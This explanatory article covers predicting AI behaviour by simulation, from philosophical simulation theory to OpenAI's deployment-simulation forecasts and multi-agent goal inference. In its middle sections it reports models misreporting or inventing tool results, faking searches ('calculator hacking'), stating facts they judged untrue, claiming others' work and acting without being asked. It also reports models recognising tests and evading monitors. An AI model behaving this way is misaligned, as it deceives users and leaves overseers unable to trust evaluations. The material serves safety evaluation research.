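# Predicting and explaining one AI system by simulating it with another

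## What it means to predict a system by simulating its decisions

An AI system can predict another's behaviour in two broad ways. It can use stored information about the other system, such as a log of its past answers. Or it can run something that works like the other system, give it the situation the other system will face, and use the output as its prediction. This second method is prediction by simulation. The system being predicted is the *target*, and the system used to predict it is the *simulator*. A simulator might be a copy of the target, an existing model that resembles it, a smaller model trained on the target's answers, or the predictor's own policy, run from the target's position.

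A simulator can match its target's outputs, its reasons or its internal computation, and it can match the outputs without matching the other two. Two chess programs may play the same move, one because it searched ahead and the other because it found the position in a table. Someone who knows only the move knows little about how either program will play its next game. To match reasons, the same features of the situation must determine the answer in both systems, so that changing those features changes both answers. Matching the computation is stricter still, because two systems can respond to the same features through different internal steps.

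Philosophers worked through much of this in the 1980s and 1990s, with people in place of machines.

### Simulation theory and theory-theory

People constantly predict what others will do, and they are mostly right. Philosophers and cognitive scientists long assumed that people do this by applying a theory of minds that they use but cannot state, a view called theory-theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) gives an example of a principle such a theory might contain: if someone wants an outcome and believes that a certain action will bring it about, then, other things being equal, they will decide to take it. Supporters of theory-theory disagree about where the knowledge comes from. Some think children build it from evidence, much as scientists do, and others think a good part of it is innate.

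In 1986 Robert Gordon and Jane Heal argued against this view in separate articles, and Alvin Goldman joined them in 1989. Their alternative, simulation theory, holds that people mostly don't need a theory of minds because they can experiment on their own minds instead.

Stich and Nichols (1992), two critics of prediction by simulation, explain how it works in *Folk Psychology* with the example of an engineer who wants to know how a new plane will behave at a certain speed. She can calculate the answer from aerodynamic theory or test a model of the plane in a wind tunnel. The test requires a little theory, since she has to know which properties of the plane to copy, but most of the prediction comes from observing the model. If she had no tunnel and only imagined the test, she couldn't predict the result unless she already knew a good deal about planes. Imagining a person is different, because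 the person doing the imagining can use their own human decision-making.

On this account, a person's decision mechanism normally turns beliefs and desires into a choice, which it passes to the systems that control movement. To simulate somebody else, the predictor disconnects their own decision mechanism from those systems, feeds it pretend beliefs and desires that match the other person's, and treats the resulting choice as a forecast. Stich and Nichols call this off-line simulation. People can also predict their own decisions this way. Gordon's example is a man who wonders what he would do if he believed there was a burglar in the basement, and finds out by pretending to believe it and seeing what he decides. The predictor doesn't need to know anything about how deciding works. The forecast will tend to be right if the two decision mechanisms are alike and the pretend inputs are close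 to the real ones.

Gordon thought simulation was the simpler theory because it needs no separate stock of laws about people. Stich and Nichols were not persuaded, because a decision mechanism can't predict another person's behavior by itself. Something also has to disconnect it from action, supply the pretend inputs and interpret the result as a fact about the other person. They expected this to be hard to get working smoothly, and it is also hard to make one language model stand in for another.

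Daniel Dennett pointed out that if he pretends to be a suspension bridge in a high wind, whatever he imagines will come from his knowledge of physics. He asked why pretending to be another person should be any different. Heal and Goldman answered that a person is like another person in a way that a person isn't like a bridge, and that when two systems are similar, running the process in one can produce the prediction about the other. Frank Jackson objected that the simulator must then at least hold a theory that people are similar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records the reply that salt dissolves because of its molecular structure, which requires no knowledge of chemistry on the salt's part. Simulation does seem to work this way. If the two systems are similar, the simulator will work whether or not anyone has checked, but a user who hasn't checked has no good reason to rely on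 it.

Explaining an action is harder than predicting it. To predict, the simulator runs forwards from beliefs and desires to a choice. To explain, it starts with a choice that somebody has already made and tries out pretend inputs until some of them produce that choice. This is harder because many different inputs can produce the same choice. Stich and Nichols imagine a stranger in a restaurant who comes up and speaks in a foreign language. Perhaps he believes that the diners speak only that language and wants to ask them something, or perhaps he wants to impress them or make them laugh. Background evidence rules out some candidates (a dour man probably isn't joking), but often several remain. Gordon and Goldman both then have the simulator fall back on whatever seems natural to itself, which Gordon calls the "principle of least pretending". This is a fair rule of thumb for two people from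 the same town, but when two AI systems have different training, nobody knows in advance whether what comes naturally to one comes naturally to the other.

### The argument from surprising errors

Stich and Nichols then used the main selling point of simulation against it. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose people predict each other by running their own decision mechanism off-line.
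2. Any quirk in that mechanism will then show up in the simulation too, even if the predictor has never heard of it.
3. So, given the right pretend inputs, people should foresee each other's odd behaviour as readily as their sensible behaviour.
4. In fact they often fail to foresee the odd behaviour.
5. So they aren't simulating. They are applying a theory, and the theory has gaps where the quirks are.

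A prediction is "cognitively penetrable" if it depends on what the predictor happens to know about psychology. This should be true of predictions made from a theory but not of those made by simulation.

For the fourth step they drew on experiments in social psychology. In one, shoppers judged the quality of identical garments laid out in a row and could keep the one they picked. They heavily preferred garments at the right-hand end, and nearly all of them denied that position had affected their choice. Most people who imagine the scene expect that they would see no difference and choose at random. In another experiment, a seller handed some buyers a one-dollar lottery ticket, let others choose theirs, and later tried to buy the tickets back. Buyers who had been handed a ticket asked for $1.96 on average, while those who had chosen asked for $8.67. When Stich described the experiment to several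 large undergraduate classes, almost nobody predicted the result. In a third set of studies, experimenters convinced people that they were good at telling real suicide notes from fakes, then showed them that the evidence was bogus. People kept the belief, though a generation of social psychologists had assumed that such a debriefing would eliminate it.

A simulationist can reply that the mechanism was fine and the pretend inputs were wrong. Stich and Nichols's wording allows this reply, since they claim only that a simulator with the right input will reproduce the quirk. Their examples allow it too. Before asking readers what they would do, Stich and Nichols tell them that the garments are identical, which no shopper knew. They ask readers to imagine being both kinds of ticket-buyer in turn, whereas each real buyer had been only one. And the psychologists who expected debriefing to work had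 never believed the bogus results, so they had no such belief that could persist.

This reply is a good one, but if a simulationist can blame every failure on the inputs, no failure will ever count against the theory. The reply is credible only when someone corrects the inputs and checks whether the prediction improves.

Goldman attributes one family of mistakes to the predictor's own beliefs and preferences. To simulate another person, she has to keep them out of the process, or "quarantine" them, which takes effort. If she fails, her own beliefs affect the simulation and she predicts what she herself would do. For example, people tend to assume that others know what they know, a bias that psychologists call the curse of knowledge. Gordon had cited a classic experiment with young children in which a puppet called Maxi puts his chocolate in a box and goes out, and his mother moves it to the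 cupboard. When asked where Maxi will look, five-year-olds choose the box, but three-year-olds tend to choose the cupboard, where they know the chocolate is.

Leakage can't explain all childhood errors, because in some of them children deny that others know what they know themselves. In experiments by Heinz Wimmer and colleagues, which Stich and Nichols emphasize, a child learned that a container held only one kind of sweet and that an adult had moved one sweet from it into a bag. Four-year-olds worked out what was in the bag, but most of them denied that another child with the same information could know. A child who was projecting her own mind onto the other would have said that the other child knew. Stich and Nichols explain the error by proposing that children this age have a theory of how people come to know things that doesn't yet include inference.

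Heal instead limited simulation to processes in which one thought leads rationally to another. This covers someone ordering sushi because they want sushi, but not the effects of a drug or, presumably, a preference for the right-hand pantyhose. Stich and Nichols (1997) called this restriction unprincipled in *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation*. It would also exclude irrational failures, which are often what people interested in AI systems want to predict.

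Most philosophers now expect that people use some mixture of simulation and theory, though they haven't settled the proportions. But the second step of the argument holds for machines regardless of how people do it. If a simulator shares the target's mechanism and gets the right inputs, it should also share the target's strange mistakes, including those nobody has noticed yet.

### Translate, run, translate back

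To apply off-line simulation to an AI system, someone translates the target system's situation into inputs for the simulator, runs the simulator, and translates its output into a prediction of what the target will do.

Simmons (2025), in *Heads or Tails*, gives a formal version of this scheme, using a language model that simulates a coin toss. An observer has a causal model of the coin, $M_O$, with probabilities $\Pr_O$ for the states the coin might start in. The language model is $M_L$, and $\Pr_L$ covers the prompts the observer might use together with the randomness in the model's sampling. A map $\tau_O$ turns the words that come out into outcomes for the coin. The simulation succeeds when

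$$M_O(\Pr_O) = \tau_O(M_L(\Pr_L))$$

or, in the approximate version, when the distance between the two sides is below some small threshold. On the left are the odds the observer expects of the coin, and on the right are the odds that come out of prompting the model and translating its replies.

Even a simulation of a coin flip can fail in several ways. One of Simmons's models gives "Heads" a probability of 0.51 and "Tails" 0.49, which is nearly perfect. But if the software always picks the most likely word, the model answers "Heads" every time. Simmons measured an error of 0.5 with that rule and about 0.01 when the software drew at random between the two words, where 0 is a perfect match. Another model fails only because the observer counts just "Heads" and "Tails" as outcomes, and the model gives other replies. Counting "H" and "T" as well fixes the simulation without any change to the model.

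This definition has two limits when applied to an AI target. It compares the simulator with the observer's model of the target rather than with the target itself, so an observer whose model is wrong can certify a simulator that shares the mistake. In the coin example, it also compares only overall frequencies. The observer uses the same prompts whether the coin is about to land heads or tails, so a successful simulator gets the odds right but can't predict any single toss. A forecast of what an AI agent will do in a particular case has to do more than match overall frequencies.

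Suppose a shop wants to know whether its customer-service chatbot will refund a customer who has lost the receipt, and it uses a different language model as the simulator. The forecast can go wrong in at least four ways:

- The simulator may have the wrong mechanism: its training was different, and it weighs such cases differently.
- It may get the wrong inputs, for instance because the chatbot works under a page of hidden instructions that nobody copied into the simulator's prompt.
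- Someone may misread its output, counting "I'll pass this to a colleague" as a refusal when in this shop it usually ends in a refund.
- The simulator's own knowledge may leak in. If its training covered a consumer law that the chatbot's did not, its answer may follow the law while the chatbot's follows something else.

Leakage is hard to prevent in a language model because leaving a fact out of the prompt doesn't remove it from what the network learned in training. In the extreme case, known as the task-solving shortcut, the simulator answers the question itself instead of working out how the target would answer.

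An observer who sees only the wrong forecast can't tell which of the four faults caused it. Researchers who work on machines have an advantage over Stich and Nichols because they can often change one thing at a time. If they give the simulator the target's exact prompt and the forecast is still wrong, missing words in the prompt weren't the cause.

The shop could also skip simulation and learn a statistical rule. Its records might show that the chatbot refuses nineteen in twenty requests above a certain sum, and a program that had learned this would predict ordinary cases well. Stich and Nichols would count the program as a theory even if it were a neural network with no explicit rules, because they use "theory" for any stored body of information about a subject. They distinguish predictions that come from the kind of mechanism that makes the decisions from predictions that come from a separate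 store of facts about those decisions. The difference matters in practice for unfamiliar cases, where the chatbot may have a quirk that never appeared in the records. A copy of the chatbot would have the same quirk, but a rule learned from the records would have no particular reason to include it.

An accurate prediction doesn't show whether the predictor used simulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates this with Rosanna the Super-Reasoner, who forms a mental picture of a yellow banana by reasoning from her detailed knowledge of vision, without using her visual system. Her picture may be as good as anyone's, but by the encyclopedia's definition she hasn't simulated seeing. Similarly, a language model that correctly predicts another model's answer may have reasoned from knowledge about that model without simulating its decision.

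### Why 90% agreement can mean nothing

A predictor can match most of a target's answers without using any information about the target. If the target answers 900 of 1,000 yes/no questions correctly, a predictor that answers every question correctly will agree with it on those 900. The predictor would then have 90% accuracy at predicting the target's behaviour, but it would have missed all 100 of the target's errors.

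Here is how it compares with three other invented predictors. One is as accurate as the target but makes unrelated mistakes, so it matches the target's errors only by luck. The other two have some information about where the target goes wrong, but they also raise false alarms, meaning they predict errors on questions the target gets right.

| Predictor | Target's right answers predicted (of 900) | Target's errors predicted (of 100) | Overall agreement | Average of the two rates |
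|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always correct | 900 | 0 | 90% | 50% |
| As accurate as the target, unrelated mistakes | 810 | 10 | 82% | 50% |
| Cautious about expecting errors | 870 | 40 | 91% | 68% |
| Bold about expecting errors | 820 | 60 | 88% | 76% |

The bold predictor predicts 60 of the target's errors, but its overall agreement is lower than that of a baseline that ignores the target and always gives the correct answer. The cautious predictor beats this baseline by only one point. Overall agreement is therefore a poor guide here, and it becomes a worse one as the target becomes more accurate. If the target is right 99% of the time, the baseline scores 99%.

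The remedy is to score the target's errors separately from its right answers, and to report the gain over a baseline that uses no information about the target. The gain is often expressed as a share of the largest possible gain, $(a-b)/(1-b)$, where $a$ is the predictor's agreement with the target and $b$ is the baseline's. The cautious predictor gains 0.01 out of a possible 0.10, or 10%. The average in the last column serves a similar purpose, since both predictors that use no information about the target score exactly 50%.

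We should also count false alarms, because a predictor that always expected the target to be wrong would foresee all 100 errors but have an overall agreement of 10%.

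## Running the target itself on stand-in inputs

Sometimes the target can serve as its own simulator. Two programs in a game may be able to run each other's code, and a company that has trained a language model can run it as often as it likes before releasing it. The simulator then has the same decision mechanism as the target, and only the situation is simulated, so if the forecast is wrong, either the inputs were wrong or somebody misread the outputs.

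Realistic inputs are hard to choose because developers don't know what users will type. Many safety tests use prompts written for the purpose, or real prompts that made an earlier model misbehave. These can show that a model is capable of some bad behaviour, but they are a poor guide to how often it will happen in ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) gave new models the openings of conversations that people had had with older ones.

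### Replaying old conversations

Suppose model $Y$ is in use and the company is about to release model $X$. Deployment simulation then has five steps:

1. Take a uniform random sample of user messages from conversations with $Y$, after software has removed identifying details. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have $X$ write the next response.
3. Search the responses automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
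4. For each kind on the list, have a grader label every response. The grader is another language model (GPT-5 Thinking in this study) with fixed instructions, and the share of responses it flags is the forecast.
5. After the release, run the same grader on $X$'s real responses and compare the two rates.

Williams and colleagues write $r_c(X \to Y)$ for the rate at which $X$ shows misbehaviour $c$ when answering $Y$'s users, and use it to forecast $r_c(X)$, $X$'s rate after release. Like Simmons's coin toss, this method predicts frequencies rather than single cases, but here they check the forecast against the target's own later behaviour.

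The study covers four releases, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracks 20 categories; eleven are disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the rest are forms of deception, such as inventing a search result. The team excluded business customers, conversations with file attachments, and users who hadn't agreed to let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, so the rates cover only part of ChatGPT's traffic.

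Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind. The team registered a first set before the model's release, improved its software, and registered a second set on 20 April 2026. By then GPT-5.4 was in use, but nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes.

### Better than difficult prompts, level with last year's rates

To measure error, Williams and colleagues divide the larger of two rates by the smaller:

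$$\max\left(\frac{r_1}{r_2}, \frac{r_2}{r_1}\right)$$

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, forecasts of 15 and 6.67 are both off by that factor. The largest errors could be roughly ten times bigger.

The team first compared the simulation with OpenAI's difficult prompts, which are real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The comparison covers only disallowed content. In 13 cases, the rate of some category changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in seven (54%). Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were ties, because no model failed any of the extremism prompts. When small changes are included, the simulation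 was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

A much cheaper baseline did better. It assumes that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the previous one did, so it uses one system's record to predict another and runs no simulation at all. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, but it didn't win overall. The registered test scored each forecast $p$ by

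$$-\frac{1}{N}\left[K \log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)\right]$$

where $K$ is the number of flagged responses among $N$. The score is lower when the forecast makes the observed count less surprising. The simulation's average score was slightly worse than the baseline's, mostly because of two large misses. Here are some of the rates behind that result, per 100,000 responses:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
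|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Stating facts it has privately judged untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Williams and colleagues note that the simulation beat the baseline in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. That comparison favors the simulation, because the baseline always predicts no change. It is therefore badly wrong in those categories by definition and nearly right in the other nine, where it beat the simulation in six. Before a release, nobody knows which categories will change. Still, the simulation can predict changes, which the baseline never can, and it correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misreport tool results about three times as often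 as GPT-5.2.

Predicted and measured rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 category-release pairs. But some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times more common than others, so any forecast that ranks them roughly right will correlate well. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for the previous model's record.

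The simulation had both its best and worst results on calculator hacking, the last row of the table. This behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, which used its browser tool to do sums while behaving as though it had run a search. Nobody had thought to test for it. When the team later replayed older conversations with GPT-5.1, the automated search found the behaviour, so running it before release would have caught the problem. Records of earlier models could not have revealed it. But this is a single, fairly common behaviour that the team already knew about when it ran the search. For the model three releases later in the numbering, the simulation forecast that calculator hacking would nearly disappear, but it was 21 times more common than forecast.

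### Where the errors came from

After the release, the team could separate two causes of error by having GPT-5.4 answer its own users' messages inside the simulation. Leaving out the category, the ratio of forecast to outcome splits into two factors:

$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}$$

The first factor on the right measures the error from using conversations with GPT-5.2 in place of conversations with GPT-5.4. The second compares GPT-5.4 in the simulation with GPT-5.4 in real use, and would equal 1 if the simulation were perfect.

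The second factor, rather than the old conversations, caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect imitation of the real environment, the worst error would have been about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was the software that drew responses from the model, which differed from the software ChatGPT used, and they have since fixed this. Having the exact model isn't quite the same as having the exact mechanism, because the software and tools around a model also affect what it does.

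Removing personal details to protect privacy may also distort the result. In the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a safety report for its next model, OpenAI suspected that this step made the grader wrongly flag facts as fabricated.

The old conversations can also be a source of error. People may bring new kinds of work to a more capable model or reply to it differently, and the simulation covers only one response at a time. Simulating several turns didn't noticeably help in early experiments. Traffic also changes while a model stays the same. For the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although OpenAI was also updating the models' instructions during that time. The team had drawn its conversations from a long period and concluded that the most recent ones might have worked better.

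*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested outdated inputs by replaying about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. About two thirds of the conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. GPT-5.1 still showed calculator hacking on these inputs at close to its real rate. In the main study, the average error rose only from 1.75 with recent private conversations to 2.44 with WildChat. But old chats contain little of the long, tool-based work that agents do, and in the six categories that Sheahan and Carroll thought most relevant to agents, errors were about 37 times larger than in the others.

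Even a perfectly realistic sample can miss rare behaviour. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. Developers still need to look for such failures with adversarial tests.

### Imitating the tools as well

A coding agent may call tools hundreds of times in one task to read files, run programs or contact other computers. Each result affects what it does next, so replaying only the user's messages is not enough. A developer also cannot safely connect an untested model to live systems, because it might do the damage that the test is meant to predict.

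Williams and colleagues had a second language model play the part of the tools. When the agent issues a command, this tool simulator writes the reply. On its own it did so badly, and the team gave it four kinds of help:

- the original conversation, so that it could repeat the real reply to an identical command, errors included;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could actually run some commands;
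- a database of real commands and replies from other conversations;
- read-only access to network services.

They tried this on roughly 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to its coding agent, Codex. GPT-5.5 was the target, the original conversations came from GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.4 also simulated the tools. To check realism, they showed another copy of GPT-5.4 one real and one simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. Without the extra help, it mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all four kinds of help, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

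This is encouraging, but the judge was the same model that wrote the simulated replies, and a more capable target might notice things it missed. A reply can also look realistic but differ from what the real system would have returned. The original conversation is the best protection against this, but it helps least when the new model takes a different path from the old one, which is when a forecast would be most useful. In a more direct check, GPT-5.4 misbehaved at about the same rates in the simulation as in the real tasks.

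OpenAI used the method before releasing GPT-5.5 and found that the model was slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4. For instance, it more often treated existing work as its own or took action when the user had only asked a question. Nearly all of the misalignment was minor. Misalignment at the second-highest severity level occurred in 0.01% of cases for both models, and none occurred at the highest level.

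### When the target recognises a test

A language model can sometimes detect that it is being tested, and may then behave differently. So even if a forecast comes from running the target itself on a word-for-word copy of the user's request, it can still be wrong because something else in the input reveals the test.

Williams and colleagues measured this in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave a separate copy of the model a complete conversation and asked whether it was a test. Monitors also searched the target's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for statements that it was in an alignment test and, separately, for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how somebody is checking or overseeing it.

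| Source of the conversation | Classified as a test | Target states it is being tested | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking (gaming the scoring) | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming problems) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics competition) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

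The replayed conversations looked almost exactly like real ones, while the purpose-built tests were easy to recognise as tests. The separate copy relied mostly on format to identify tests, such as exam-style questions. Recognising a test needn't change the target's answer, and probably makes little difference to a maths problem. In the scheming tests, though, a monitor rated the average influence of metagaming on the target's decisions at 50.5 out of 100, compared with 0.05 in the simulation.

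The simulated rates are slightly lower than the real ones. In the forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one participant attributed the difference to models becoming suspicious when a tool fails or a file changes unexpectedly, which seems to happen less often in simulations without imitated tools.

A more serious limitation is that GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations it had started itself in this experiment. In a real forecast, the earlier replies come from a different model. The target might notice that they aren't in its own style, and these figures don't account for that clue.

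Newer models may also be harder to fool. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that test awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. In September 2026, the AI news site Transformer quoted the testing organisation Apollo Research as saying that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship model, recognised tests so often that its low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment.

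The graders may also fail with such models. They often have to read the target's chain of thought to catch deception, and OpenAI reported in Astra's system card that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison after release wouldn't reveal this failure, because the same grader labels both the simulated and the real responses. If it misses deception in both, the forecast will look accurate.

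## Using an agent's own policy to predict another agent

Two agents that meet in a game usually can't run copies of each other, but each can run its own decision mechanism from the other's position. This is the closest thing in AI to the off-line simulation that simulation theorists described in people. The approach goes back to *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu, Denton and colleagues, 2018), which calls its method Self Other-Modeling (SOM) and cites Gordon's 1986 article among its inspirations.

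SOM agents learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. An agent's *policy*, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in each situation $s$. A *goal* $z$ is an extra input that specifies which outcomes earn reward in the current game, such as the colour of coin to collect. The policy then becomes $\pi(a \mid s, z)$, so the same network can steer the agent towards red coins when $z$ is red and blue coins when $z$ is blue. A SOM agent simulates another player by running this network with a different $z$.

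### How Self Other-Modeling works

In SOM's games, both players see the whole board, but neither sees the other's goal and they can't communicate. The best way to play depends on both goals, so a player who works out the other's goal can earn more reward. A SOM agent uses simulation to infer that goal from the other player's past moves.

Each agent has one set of network weights, $\theta$, and uses it in two function calls:

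$$f_{self}(s_{self},\ z_{self},\ \tilde{z}_{other};\ \theta)$$

$$f_{other}(s_{other},\ \tilde{z}_{other},\ z_{self};\ \theta)$$

The first goal in the brackets belongs to the player about to move, and the second to the player waiting. To choose its own move, the agent enters its own goal first and its guess about the other's goal, $\tilde{z}_{other}$, second. To simulate the other player, it swaps the two goals and marks the other's square as the position of the player to move. The output is what the agent itself would do in that position with the guessed goal.

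A game then goes like this:

1. The agent starts with equal weight on every possible goal.
2. On its turn, it enters the goal with the most weight into $f_{self}$ as its guess, and moves.
3. When the other player moves, the agent runs $f_{other}$ and computes the loss $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gave to the move the other player actually made.
4. It calculates how the loss would change if the guessed goal changed, and shifts the guess in the direction that lowers the loss. This is gradient descent on the goal, with $\theta$ held fixed. The agent repeats it, usually ten times, for each move it observes.
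5. After the game, ordinary reinforcement learning updates $\theta$ using the agent's own reward.

Gradient descent needs a quantity that varies smoothly, but the goal here is a colour, which is a discrete choice. Raileanu and colleagues therefore replace that choice with a smooth random approximation called a Gumbel-softmax sample.

The second function call also lets some of the agent's own knowledge into the simulation, because it passes in the agent's true goal as the waiting player's goal. The real opponent can't see that goal and may have guessed it wrong. This small case of the curse of knowledge presumably matters most in the first few moves, when the opponent has little evidence of the agent's goal.

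### An example with three moves

Suppose another player stands in the middle of a grid. A red coin is two squares up and two to the left, a blue coin is two up and two to the right, and a green coin is three squares down. The observing agent's own policy nearly always moves towards its goal and gives each move in a wrong direction a probability of 0.05.

To keep the arithmetic short, assume that a mixture of goals produces the matching mixture of action probabilities, and that the agent takes one large gradient step per move instead of ten small ones. Let each goal $k$ have a score $z_k$, which a softmax function turns into a weight $w_k$, and let $p_k$ be the probability of the observed move under that goal. Gradient descent then gives

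$$z_k \leftarrow z_k + \eta\left(\frac{w_k\, p_k}{\sum_j w_j\, p_j} - w_k\right)$$

so a goal's score rises if it predicted the move better than the current mixture did. With a step size $\eta$ of 3, three observed moves have this effect:

| Observed move | Probability under red, blue, green | Weight afterwards on red, blue, green |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| Up | 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 | 44%, 44%, 12% |
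| Right | 0.05, 0.60, 0.05 | 7%, 88%, 5% |
| Up | 0.25, 0.45, 0.05 | 6%, 91%, 3% |

The first move rules out green but little else. The second separates red from blue, and the third adds almost no information, because a player heading for either coin might well go up from there. After two moves, the agent would already be playing as though its partner's colour were blue.

### Results in three games

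Raileanu and colleagues compared SOM with three baselines. The first had no model of the other player, the second had an extra output that learned to predict the other player's next action, and the third learned the same prediction in a separate network. They also trained an agent that received the other player's true goal, to show how well an agent could do if it always guessed the goal correctly.

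In the coin game, two partners share an 8×8 grid with 12 coins in three colours, and each has ten moves. Both receive the reward

$$R = n_1^2 + n_2^2 - n_3^2$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ count the coins the pair collected in each player's colour, and $n_3$ counts coins in the colour that belongs to neither. SOM earned more than all three baselines. The baselines picked up as many of the harmful coins as of their partner's coins, so they had evidently not learned to use the partner's colour. Two of them could predict the partner's next action about half the time, which shows that a fair match on outputs needn't reveal the reason behind them.

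The recipe game is competitive because each player needs three items, such as two suns and a star, and there are only enough for one player to finish. SOM won about 75–80% of its games against the baselines, which won about 15–20%, but lost by a large margin to the agent that knew the true goal.

SOM gained least in the door game, where one player must stand on a switch to hold a door open while the other walks through to a goal. It still did better than the baselines on average, but its lead over the two that predicted actions was smaller. An agent can simulate only a role it has learned to play, so each agent had to master both roles before it could use its own policy to simulate its partner. Agents also took longer to identify their partner's goal, which left less time to act on it.

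Across the games, SOM identified the other player's goal in roughly 60–80% of episodes. Raileanu and colleagues counted a guess as correct only if it stayed correct until the end, which excludes lucky guesses along the way. Taking five gradient steps per move instead of one raised the reward in the coin game by 6.9%, while going from 10 to 20 added less than 0.45%. The repeated steps also made SOM take longer to train than any baseline.

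### How a slip looks like a different goal

SOM assumes that two agents with the same goal would act alike:

$$\pi_{other}(a \mid s, z) = \pi_{self}(a \mid s, z)$$

This was a fair assumption in the experiments, because the players had learned the same games by much the same method. Even in the recipe game, where SOM faced other kinds of agent, all the agents had first practised on the same recipes, and SOM started from a pretrained copy of the simplest baseline's network. Raileanu and colleagues left new partners and partners unlike the agent itself to future work.

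Suppose the other player in the same example is clumsy and its goal is the red coin. It goes up, then steps right by mistake. The observing agent sees the same moves as before, so it again puts 88% of the weight on blue. Its own policy almost never makes that mistake, and it can adjust only the goal, so it interprets the other player's clumsiness as a different goal. In the coin game, it might then collect blue coins, which would reduce both players' reward.

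An observer can avoid this by treating skill as a second unknown. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) models an actor with beliefs $b$ and goal $g$ by

$$P(a \mid b, g) = \frac{\exp(-\beta\, \hat{Q}_g(b,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(-\beta\, \hat{Q}_g(b,a'))}$$

where $\hat{Q}_g(b,a)$ is the estimated cost of the best plan for reaching the goal after action $a$. A high $\beta$ describes an actor who nearly always takes the cheapest route, and a $\beta$ near zero describes one who moves almost at random. If we count each square as one unit of cost, the step to the right is $e^{2\beta}$ times as likely under blue as under red. That is about 12 times for $\beta = 1.25$, close to the ratio in the table, but only 1.6 times for $\beta = 0.25$. An observer who knew that the player was clumsy would hardly change its mind.

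A player's consistent habits are harder to handle than its random errors. A clumsy player's errors go in all directions and later moves tend to correct them, but a player that always keeps close to the right-hand wall gives the same misleading evidence at every step. No value of $\beta$ describes this habit, because the formula makes actions less likely when they are worse for the player's goal, and so it can't represent a preference for a worse action. Observing more of these moves would only increase SOM's confidence in the wrong goal.

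### Learning a separate model of other agents

The alternative is to learn how other agents behave without assuming that they resemble the observer. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained a network called ToMnet to watch agents in small grid worlds and predict what they would do next. It has three parts. A character net summarises how the agent behaved in past episodes, a mental-state net summarises what it has done so far in the current one, and a prediction net combines the two summaries with the current state:

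$$\hat{\pi}(a \mid x,\ e_{char},\ e_{mental})$$

ToMnet's weights store what the agents in its training set have in common, and the two summaries store what is specific to the agent it is predicting. This makes ToMnet a theory rather than a simulation by Stich and Nichols's definition.

One experiment is directly relevant to the confusion of habits with goals. Most of the agents were penalised 0.01 per step and walked to their favourite object wherever it was. The other 20% were penalised 0.5 per step and generally took the closest object. If ToMnet observed an agent making a long trip to an orange object, it predicted that the agent would go for orange again from any starting point. If it observed an agent taking a nearby green object, it mostly predicted that the agent would take another nearby object, whatever the colour. A SOM agent that had learned under the low penalty would have inferred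 that the second agent preferred green.

Rabinowitz and colleagues also trained ToMnet on 120 neural-network agents with different abilities and tested it on 120 others. Some agents were blind, some could see a small area but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. ToMnet inferred each agent's kind from its past behaviour, without labels. It also split the agents without memory into two groups that the researchers hadn't known about. One group followed the walls with the right-hand rule and the other with the left-hand rule.

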